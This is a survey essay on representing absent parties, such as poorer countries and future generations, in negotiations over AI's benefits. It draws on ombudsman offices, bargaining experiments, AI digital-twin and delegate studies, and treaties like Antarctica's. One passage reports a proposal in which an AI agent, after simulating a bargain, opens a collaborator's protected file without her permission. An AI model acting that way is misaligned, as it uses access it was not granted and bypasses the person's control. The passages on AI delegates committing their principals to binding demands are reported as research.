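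Countries without leading AI companies have no settled representative. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) call for research to identify "champions" for the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West. They suggest India could be one, because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI.

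India's large market gives it bargaining power, but it would still need permission from Kenya or Peru to negotiate for them. India might also accept favourable terms for itself and leave the others with little, which is the principal-agent problem again. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that people disagree about what "benefits" means. Some governments may want cheap access to foreign AI systems, while others want the capacity to build and control their own, so a representative who misjudged their preferences could win a concession that few of them valued. The countries could reduce these risks by agreeing on instructions for a common negotiator and keeping the right to reject the result, much as the European Union's members do in trade talks.

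### Offices for people not yet born

People in Kenya and Peru could authorise India to represent them, but future people can't authorise anyone, so some parliaments have appointed officials to look after future people's interests. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman* (Krajnyák, 2023) compares several of these offices.

In Hungary, parliament elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp as the first Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in May 2008, after three failed rounds of voting. He had a staff of 35 and could tell a person or company that was illegally damaging the environment to stop. If they didn't, he could ask a court to stop them and make them repair the damage. He could also bring cases before the Constitutional Court.

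The office lasted less than four years. Under a new constitution, which took effect at the start of 2012, parliament merged three of Hungary's four commissioners into a single office. The defender of future generations became a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy can investigate, advise and propose laws, but can't sue polluters or order them to stop. He has to ask the Commissioner to bring a case before the Constitutional Court. Fülöp had challenged the abolition of the old system in that court, but the new Commissioner, his legal successor, didn't pursue the case, and the judges rejected it.

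The loss may have mattered less than it seems. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp seldom used his powers against polluters, because people saw that as the environmental authorities' job. The deputy can still influence decisions through argument. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. Hungary's president had brought the case, and both he and the court drew on the deputy's submission.

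Israel's parliament went further than Hungary's and abolished its Commission for Future Generations, which it had created in 2001. The commission had the right to examine bills and to ask for time to assess them. The commissioner insisted on giving an opinion even when parliament faced a legal deadline, which gave him something close to a veto. His term ended in 2006, and parliament abolished the commission the next year, partly because of its cost and partly because members feared it had too much power over their work.

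Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The post replaced an earlier Commissioner for Sustainable Futures. The powers that Krajnyák lists are gentler. The commissioner can advise, encourage good practice, do research, and publish reports and recommendations, but none of these powers would allow the commissioner to block a decision.

Two cases are too few to show that such offices survive only if they are weak, and Hungary reorganised all its commissioners, not just the one who could sue polluters. All three offices depend on present-day politicians, who create them, appoint their heads and can take away their powers. The people the offices are meant to protect can do nothing about it. An AI agreement could make such an office harder to abolish by requiring every signatory to consent, although a powerful signatory could still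 ignore the office.

### An experiment with a spokesperson for the future

Researchers in Japan tested whether a spokesperson for future people can change a group's decision even without formal powers. In 2014 they recruited 210 students at Kochi University of Technology and arranged them in chains of three-person groups, with each group representing a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of two sums of money and decide how to divide it. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Whenever a group chose A, both sums fell by 900 yen for the next group. The first four groups in a chain would earn 9,000 yen in total if they all chose A and 10,800 yen if they all chose B.

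In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Her own pay still depended on what her group chose and how it divided the money. Groups with a representative chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) in the five chains without one.

The representatives seem to have persuaded some of the other members of their groups. By the end of the discussion, 54% of these members favoured B, compared with 28% of the people in groups without a representative. The groups with a representative also talked for longer, averaging almost six minutes rather than three and a half. The effect was clearest in groups where a questionnaire showed that at least one member cared relatively little about other people's outcomes, but participants answered it after making their decision, which could have influenced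 their answers.

The representatives' loyalty was less impressive. Of the 33 whose final opinion the researchers could classify, 10 favoured A, against the interests of the people they represented. With an equal division, choosing A gained each of them only 300 yen. The principal-agent problem appeared despite tiny stakes and clear instructions.

The researchers warn that Japanese students may have felt strong pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. Participants could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, which is impossible with people who will live in 2150. Future people will probably get far less than one voice in three in talks about AI. Because each group could read its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, the 60 decisions came from only 12 independent chains, so the result is less certain than a test that treats the groups as independent would suggest.

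The representatives also had an unusually easy task, because they knew exactly what later groups would want, which was more money. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a spokesperson can get a group to take known interests seriously, but it can't show whether she would represent people well if nobody knew what they wanted.

### Trustees, delegates and unformed preferences

A delegate follows the instructions of the party she represents, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what would be best. The politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. Political theorists often associate the opposing view with James Madison, who described representative government as delegation to a small number of citizens elected by the rest.

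In 2009 Rehfeld argued that the distinction between delegates and trustees combines several separate questions, including whose good the representative pursues and whose judgement she relies on. A government could tell its negotiator to seek only its own country's good, as a delegate might, but let her judge which deal achieves that.

Suppose a country tells a delegate to refuse any deal that gives it less than 40% of the sunlight that machines collect in space. The other side offers 30% of the sunlight and 60% of the minerals, and new research shows that the minerals are worth far more. The delegate has to refuse or ask for new instructions, whereas a trustee could accept. But a trustee who had secretly been promised a job by the other side might accept a bad deal and also say that the minerals were worth more. A delegate is easier to check because the country can compare the deal with the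 instructions it gave.

A party with unformed preferences can give few instructions, so it needs something closer to a trustee, who will know some of its needs. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment argued in 2002 that future people's specific preferences may be hard to determine, but that it is reasonable to assume they will need food, clean water and energy. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss holds that each generation should preserve the next one's options, quality of life and access to natural resources. A trustee could fairly confidently defend a minimum provision and a wide choice on these grounds, but she would have much less reason for confidence in giving up all the minerals for more sunlight.

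A trustee may also shape the preferences she is supposed to serve. The political theorist Michael Saward argues that representatives help to create the groups they speak for by making claims about who those groups are and what they want. Thomas Fossen responds in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* that people can exist before anyone represents them and still be partly shaped by being represented, so we can still reasonably ask whether a representative responds to them. If a trustee chose private ownership of space resources today, people who grew up with it might come to approve of it. Their approval would be rather weak evidence that she had chosen well, because they might have approved of public ownership just as much if they had grown up with that instead.

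Pitkin argued that a representative should act in people's interests while treating them as capable of judging and objecting for themselves. A trustee can do this for living people by explaining her choices and consulting them again as their views develop, but all she can do for people not yet born is leave them the power to change what she agreed to.

That power makes her more credible to the people she represents but less useful to the other side, which wants a deal that will last. She could limit the conflict by making only a guaranteed minimum permanent and letting each generation renegotiate the rest. The other side would get less certainty than it wanted and would probably offer less in return.

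## Whether AI systems could speak for absent people

A trustee has to guess what people want when she can't ask them, and she can speak for only a limited number of people at once. AI might make both problems easier. Researchers have proposed several ways to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to represent absent people in a negotiation. A model could learn one person's views and negotiate for her, or draft statements that a whole group might accept. It could also estimate what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain. In each case the AI system acts as a representative, not as a party with claims of its own.

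### A delegate for each person

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule then picks the winner. The user doesn't have to be present or even know about the discussion, though she can later correct anything the agent wrote.

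*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a delegate by its effect on the group's decision. The delegate doesn't need to use the words of the person it represents, as long as the decision is on average worth as much to the participants as it would have been if that person had taken part.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether AI models could speak for absent people, using records from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person had written an opinion, read a draft statement of the group's view, and written a critique of it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 people and tested them on the other 462. When the trained models' critiques replaced the real ones, the revised group statements lost little or none of their predicted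 support. Models without this training did clearly worse.

One participant supported a mandatory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique included the same point, while the smaller one's just agreed with the draft. Replacing only one person's critique made little difference even when the delegate performed poorly, because the system that wrote the group statements tended to disregard outliers. A delegate can therefore do well on this test when the group would have ignored the person anyway. The measure of support also came from another model, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that the strongest test is whether people endorse what a delegate does for them.

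### How closely delegates match people

In 2024 Park and colleagues built models of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard American social survey, the models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. This suggested that a fairly short conversation might be enough to make a good delegate.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other matters, to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the participants and put the same questions to their twins. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins captured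 differences between people.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They improved correlation more, but 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

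The twins were also too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and on average were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the answers of the people they were imitating. This is a serious fault in a negotiator, because many gains from trade come from differences in what people want. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of sunlight and 100 of minerals. One values each unit of sunlight at 9 and each unit of minerals at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Splitting both resources evenly is worth 500 to each country, while giving each the resource it prefers is worth 900. If both delegates used the same default and valued every unit at 5, they would see no reason to trade.

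Users of Habermolt had a similar problem. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions varied more when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, but only 33 came from such interviews. Longer notes didn't make the agents' opinions more distinctive.

Some people would get worse delegates than others. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower. The people with the least influence over an AI agreement might therefore also be represented least accurately.

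The errors were also systematic. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts' answers did, and they described online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. A delegate with these biases might accept terms from an AI company that its principal would refuse.

Better models may reduce these errors, though Peng and colleagues found little sign of it. They tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.232. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that models' survey answers can also depend on the order and labelling of the options.

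### What happens when delegates bargain

A negotiator has to do more than reproduce someone's views. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without asking for approval. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, which suggests that it predicted his tastes better than his needs.

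Anthropic also ran versions of the market that randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

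People hardly noticed the price gap between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and the stakes were small, but the random assignment makes the price gap fairly convincing.

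Models from different companies show similar gaps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The models wasted little of the available gain but divided it very unequally. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in simulated consumer markets, the seller's choice of model affected the result more than the buyer's.

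A country with a slightly weaker delegate might lose only a little in one negotiation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI assistants may negotiate far more often than people can, so such losses could accumulate. The countries and companies with the best models are likely to be ahead in AI already, so letting everyone bring their own delegate could widen their lead. The parties could require all delegates to use the same model, but they would then have to agree on who builds and inspects it.

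Even a well-informed delegate may bargain badly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about what the other side wanted, which the agents understood early on but didn't reliably use to get better terms. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement, more than how much each side valued what they were trading. In a bargain over AI's benefits, this would favour whoever made the first demand.

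### Drafting a statement the group can accept

A mediator doesn't take anyone's side. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published tests of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
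2. One model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts from each person's opinion how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. People criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write and choose a revised one.

The tests involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities more than a proportional share of the weight.

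These results concern people who were present to write their own opinions and object to the draft, so the predicted vote only helped to choose what they saw next. For absent people, the opinions and objections would also have to come from someone else. If digital delegates supplied them, the mediator's errors would be added to the delegates' errors.

Finding wording that people accept is also easier than getting them to agree on how to divide something. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from Habermolt opinions and found that specific proposals tended to lose support. Nearly everyone can endorse a fair share of AI's benefits for all, but a proposal to give each country 2% of the income from AI is likely to meet objections. Habermas didn't think that discussion had to aim at consensus, and one critic of the machine, Volpe, argues that a system designed to produce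 consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves.

The results of the comparison also depended heavily on the instructions and the judge. Telling a model to be specific raised one AI judge's rating of how practical its statements were from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5. When asked whether a specific statement represented users better than a plain one, the same judge chose the specific one in 26% of the clear-cut comparisons, while a judge from another company chose it in 87%. Nobody asked the users which statement represented them better, so it is hard to know which judge is right.

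### Simulating the bargain itself

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should act on agreements that the people affected would reach under fair conditions. Real negotiation often takes too much time or too many resources, so the AI can use virtual bargaining instead. It lists the people affected, models what each of them wants, estimates what each would get without an agreement, and then looks for the arrangement they would accept. Levine and colleagues suggest Nash's bargaining solution as one way to define the ideal agreement.

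Even a simulation can take too much effort for a minor decision. The AI should therefore choose whichever method has the highest value of:

expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

For a routine decision, an AI system may follow a simple rule. Suppose an AI agent needs a research collaborator's protected file but can't reach her. A rule against opening other people's files usually works well, but a simulated bargain might show that she would gladly give permission because the work benefits her too.

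Levine and colleagues tested four kinds of instructions on 240 such cases. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half of them. Models that simulated a bargain were right almost every time but wrote the longest responses. Models that followed rules wrote short responses but were often wrong in the cases where the usual rule failed. Letting a model choose its method gave results in between.

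However, the test is partly circular because Levine and colleagues decided the right answers themselves, using the same ideal of mutual benefit that the models were instructed to pursue in virtual bargaining. The results show that models can reason this way when asked, but not that the people in the stories would have agreed.

A simulated bargain can also be very sensitive to mistakes about whoever gains least. Suppose one arrangement gives three people gains of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 4. The products are 100 and 144, so Nash's solution is the second. If the AI estimates the third person's gain from the first arrangement as 2 instead of 1, that product rises to 200 and the AI selects the first arrangement. Overestimating her gain by one unit therefore leaves her three units worse off. A model is likely to make such errors about someone like the girl in Azerbaijan.

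Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining matters most in new situations with many parties that call for a definite agreement. Dividing the benefits of advanced AI is such a situation. A simulation could still help negotiators find proposals worth discussing, but it would be a poor reason to leave someone out of the talks.

### Predicting preferences about unfamiliar resources

Researchers can check a digital twin by asking the person it models the same question. They can't do this for a choice between star systems, because the person has no settled preference to compare with the twin's answer. By the time she has one, the agreement may already be in force.

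A model's success at predicting people's answers to familiar questions is weak evidence that it can predict their answers to unfamiliar ones. Peng and colleagues examined the default effect, people's tendency to stick with the option already selected for them. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had learned about the well-known experiment from its training text. Questions about owning sunlight in space are much less like anything people have already answered, so a model may have little to draw on except its general tendencies and science fiction.

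People tend to underestimate how much they will change, so an AI twin that copied someone's present views exactly would repeat her mistake. Researchers could instead try to build a model that predicts how her views will develop. They might test this approach by training a model only on text written before some large change, such as the spread of smartphones, and asking it what particular people would want ten years later. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but the model might do worse with a change that has no close precedent.

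People not yet born have given no interviews or answers for a model to learn from. A twin of someone living in 2150 would resemble the model in the table that had no personal information, and would mostly reflect what people had written by the time it was trained. Calling it a representative of 2150 would present today's opinions as those of future people.

Simulations are also of limited use for ordinary questions about living people. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average answer of all the twins was about as far from the true average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. If negotiators can ask ten people, the simulation adds little. It is more useful when people are hard to reach or when there are thousands of proposals to sift through, provided someone later checks the few that matter with real people.

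### Permission and control

An AI delegate could predict a person's choices perfectly and still have no right to make them. Habermolt's users at least chose to create an agent, and Anthropic's employees agreed to let Claude trade for them. A company that built a model of Peruvian farmers from survey data would have no such permission. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent people could distort decisions while making participation look broad. The danger is greater when the company supplying the delegates also stands to gain from the deal.

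People may also authorise the wrong delegate. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could hand decisions to an AI that had learned from their past choices or to one that followed their written instructions. About three quarters conveyed their preferences at least as well through their choices as through written instructions. Those who picked the AI that followed instructions believed on average that it represented them better, but it represented them worse.

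Holding a delegate accountable requires people to notice its mistakes and act on them. Only 8 of the 91 Habermolt users whose agents had submitted an opinion revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails pointing to an action that might need review. Most of the others may have been satisfied, but that wouldn't show that their agents had represented them well, since employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's market were mostly satisfied too. Correcting a Habermolt agent changes what it writes in future but not what it has already written elsewhere. The site also can't distinguish corrections of an agent's mistakes from changes in the user's opinion.

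Closer supervision can reduce the gains from bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. The AI's proposals created more total gain than people's own. People who received advice often changed or ignored it and lost some of that gain, which didn't happen when the AI acted for them. This supports giving AI delegates freedom in a game where everyone knows what each outcome is worth. But if nobody knows what a share of another star system is worth, a person's refusal to follow advice may reflect something the AI doesn't know.

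A mandate with two limits is a possible compromise. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) is a set of 1,764 test scenarios, based partly on the legal duties of human agents, in which the AI may accept some offers alone but must ask before accepting others. In 30% of the situations, the party it represents tightens the limits during the talks. A country could similarly let its delegate settle small exchanges of computing time but require a vote before the delegate gave up any permanent claim.

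### Commitments made before the talks

Such limits work only if the delegate hasn't already made a promise it can't take back. In DiGiovanni's model of bargaining between two AI agents, much is decided before they exchange offers, when each agent chooses a program, its procedure for making demands and deciding what to do if the talks fail. One agent's program can depend on the other's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other agent would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

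The bargaining phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If the demands they have committed to add up to more than the whole, each carries out its fallback plan, which could mean conflict.

An agent may want to commit early, because a rival that learns of its commitment in time might settle for less. But both agents can reason this way. If the delegates of the US and China each commit to accepting no less than 60% of all resources, no division can satisfy both, even if each country would much prefer an even split to a race. An agent might also refuse to learn about the other's commitments, to show that those commitments can't influence it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since the other agent might do the same.

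DiGiovanni's model leaves out the choices of the humans who develop the agents, but it suggests a danger for any principal who hasn't yet decided what she wants. Suppose a delegate predicts that its country will care most about sunlight, and commits to demanding 80% of it and giving up most of the minerals in return. A few years later, the country discovers that it needs the minerals. If it can cancel the commitment, the other side had little reason to believe it. Otherwise, the country is stuck with a demand based on a wrong prediction. Waiting is dangerous too, because the rival's delegate might commit first.

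In the model, the agents can make partial commitments early and leave the rest until they have learned more. DiGiovanni's examples include writing strong norms of impartiality into a published description of how an AI system should behave. Two delegates could, for instance, commit to dividing every resource equally and leave their countries to trade later, so neither would need to predict whether its country will prefer sunlight or minerals. They could also commit to a successor that makes the remaining decisions, but that would help an undecided country only if the country could still instruct the successor.

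DiGiovanni assumes that the agents' commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, which is far from true of current AI systems. But a principal can create much the same problem without new technology by promising in advance to honour whatever her delegate signs. Anthropic's employees did this for trades in snowboards and ping-pong balls. If a government did it for claims to future resources, it could be bound by deals its delegate made on the basis of a ten-minute interview.

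## Evidence from experiments and treaties on unknown resources

A government that promises to honour whatever its delegate signs may commit itself to shares of something whose value nobody knows. People have made such agreements before, in laboratory experiments for small sums and in treaties on Antarctica, the deep seabed and samples of dangerous viruses. Their ignorance sometimes had little effect and sometimes ruined the agreement, depending on what they didn't know.

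### Unknown losses and unknown thresholds

People who want to prevent a disaster may not know how bad it would be or how much effort preventing it would take. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these two kinds of ignorance separately. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the participants, so the results may apply to other dangers.

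Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a much larger sum, which stood for the disaster. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding.

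In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15 each. In the other versions, after the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel picked the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
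|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. When the threshold was 150 and everyone else bought 15 chips, a student who also bought 15 spent €6. Buying none would have saved the €6 but cost that student €15.75, mostly from the disaster. Nobody gained by buying fewer than 15 when the others bought 15, so the students only had to coordinate, and more than half bought exactly 15.

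When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. Each chip also paid every student 5 cents. A €1 chip therefore returned €2 to the group but only 20 cents to its buyer. On average, the students would have ended up with €30 each if they had all bought 20 chips and €16 each if they had bought none, yet most bought fewer than 20.

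Students who did not know the threshold also pledged more and kept fewer of their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member of each bought far fewer than pledged. When the threshold was unknown, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. When the loss was uncertain as well, 75% did.

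Better knowledge of the threshold could restore cooperation, even if it wasn't exact. With this game's payoffs, a selfish student would find the last €1 chip worth buying if the threshold lay within a range of about 16 chips or fewer, because each chip would then cut the chance of disaster by more than 6 percentage points. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know the odds of different thresholds, although it helped when members offered early on to contribute and share the burden fairly.

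For AI, not knowing how much wealth is at stake resembles not knowing the size of the loss, since two cautious powers can agree to split it evenly without knowing the total. Not knowing how large a lead would give one power a decisive strategic advantage is more like not knowing the threshold. If two powers agree that neither will get far ahead, but nobody knows what lead would be decisive, each can tell itself that one more data centre won't matter.

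The comparison is loose, since the students played a single round, couldn't punish one another and were sharing a cost rather than a gain. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a treaty can change incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so a country that expects others to join has a selfish reason to join.

### Dividing a sum of uncertain size

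In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) studied a problem closer to sharing AI's gains. Two players negotiated over how to divide a sum before chance determined its size. One would receive a fixed payment, and the other would keep whatever was left.

A player who bears the risk can end up better off than one who gets a fixed payment. Suppose two players with square-root utility are dividing a sum that will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and neither gets anything without a deal. If the sum were certain to be 100, Nash's solution would give each player 50. With the risk, it sets the fixed payment at 37.5, so the other player gets either 12.5 or 112.5. That gamble averages 62.5 and is worth as much to the player as a guaranteed 50. In this example, the risk makes only the player with the fixed payment worse off.

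In *Bargaining with a residual claimant*, Embrey and colleagues found that the players who bore the risk obtained a larger average share, and that the extra amount grew with the risk. It was sometimes large enough to leave them better off than if they had bargained over a safe sum. However, the less cautious of these players gained the most, contrary to the theory, and agreement became harder to reach as the risk increased.

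A guaranteed minimum income from AI would put most people in the position of the player with the fixed payment, while the owners of AI companies would keep the uncertain remainder. The owners could argue that their risk entitles them to a larger average share, but this argument has merit only if they could lose as well as gain. If the economy is almost certain to grow far beyond the cost of the minimum income, they bear little risk of having too little left over.

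People also bargain badly when they overestimate what they contributed. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) gave pairs of people either an easy task, which tends to make people think they did better than others, or a hard one. Their relative performance determined whether they would have a large or a small sum to divide. Negotiations failed more than three times as often after the easy task. AI companies and governments that credit themselves with most of the progress so far could make the same mistake. They might still reach an agreement if, unlike the players in this experiment, they feared losing a race as much as the powers in Forethought's model do.

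### Young's veil of uncertainty

Oran Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) tried to explain why states sometimes manage to set up common rules for a cross-border problem and sometimes fail with a similar one. Part of the answer drew on an idea from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who studied how people choose constitutions. If rules are general and will last a long time, people can't easily predict whether those rules will help or hurt them, so they have a reason to look for rules that would be acceptable whatever position they end up in.

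This is a veil of uncertainty, which Young distinguished from Rawls's veil in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). Rawls's choosers don't know their roles in society, whereas real negotiators know whom they represent but can't foresee how a particular arrangement will affect their interests over time. A government knows that its country imports copper today, for example, but not whether it will sell copper from the seabed in 50 years.

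The argument favours long agreements over temporary ones. If a deal over AI lasts only five years, each side can reasonably guess who will be ahead throughout and will bargain accordingly. But people whose values change have more to lose from a permanent deal, so negotiators may have to give up some of the veil's advantages to keep the terms flexible. Young thought that uncertainty alone was not enough and that leadership was also critical to whether talks succeed.

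Economists later tested a version of the idea with formal models. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* reports that Na and Shin showed countries can form an environmental agreement more successfully before they learn how it will affect them, and that later papers confirmed the result.

For example, suppose a treaty would cost each of two countries 10. One country would gain 25 from it and the other 5, and each is equally likely to be the one that gains more. Before they know which is which, each expects a benefit of 15 for a cost of 10, so both sign. Once they know, the country that gains less refuses, because signing would leave it 5 worse off.

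Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, agreed that this can happen but concluded that the necessary conditions are "rather the exception than the rule". In the example, ignorance helps because it hides which country will gain. If the countries were instead unsure how much the treaty would benefit them both, learning more would help them choose the right amount of effort.

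Finus and Pintassilgo also described a mechanism that can remove or even reverse the harmful effect of learning. In the example, the lucky country could make a side payment of 10 to the other, leaving each with a gain of 5, so the treaty would survive the news about who benefits. A race for a decisive strategic advantage is different because the winner may no longer need to buy anyone's consent. If so, the parties to an AI agreement have less chance of repairing it with payments later and more reason to settle the main terms early.

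### Three negotiations compared

Actual negotiators have faced several kinds of ignorance at once. The table compares two treaties with talks that are still going on.

| | Antarctica, 1959 | Deep seabed, 1982 | Pathogen samples, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was unknown? | Whether the continent had minerals worth mining | What seabed metals would earn, and when | Which disease will strike next, and where |
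| Who was at the table? | Twelve states active in Antarctica | More than 150 states | Member states of the World Health Organization |
| Who spoke for the absent? | Nobody | Governments claiming to act for mankind | Governments, mostly through regional groups |
| What happened as values became clearer? | States drafted mining rules, then banned mining | States rewrote the terms before mining began | Too early to say |

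### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The US and the Soviet Union did not recognise any of the seven claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 all nine states signed the Antarctic Treaty, along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

They agreed by leaving the question of ownership open. Under Article IV, no state has to give up its claim or recognise another's, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. The treaty is a partial agreement on how states may behave on the continent and does not divide what might be there. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, lets the parties inspect one another's stations, and has no rules on minerals.

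Not knowing what resources were there probably made agreement easier, because nobody was giving up a known oilfield. But the signatories knew their own claims, and the US and the Soviet Union each had a strong reason to keep the other from building bases there, so the veil of uncertainty was at most one cause of the agreement.

Countries outside the group had no representative at the talks. India had unsuccessfully asked the United Nations in 1956 to discuss Antarctica, and from 1983 Malaysia led a campaign there against control by a small group of states. A newcomer can gain a vote under the treaty by doing substantial research in Antarctica, which is expensive. India and Brazil qualified in 1983 and China in 1985, and by 2025 the number of voting states had grown from 12 to 29. Nobody lived permanently in Antarctica, so the signatories weren't dividing up inhabited land, as Spain and Portugal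 had done in the Americas.

Interest in Antarctic minerals grew after the oil crisis of 1973. The voting states spent six years writing a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, and adopted it in 1988. It needed the support of all seven claimants, and in 1989 two of them, Australia and France, refused to join. Environmental groups had campaigned against it. Young noted that their alliance, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, had considerable influence on Antarctic negotiations, although it had no vote. In 1991 the parties signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

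The ban has no expiry date. From 2048 any voting state can call a conference to review it, but an amendment would need ratification by all 26 states that had a vote in 1991. Rules to regulate mining would also have to be in force before the ban could end. These conditions come close to keeping the ban in place until everyone wants a change. However, if such a conference adopts an amendment that hasn't taken effect within three years, any party may withdraw from the protocol, so a state determined to mine could leave the ban behind.

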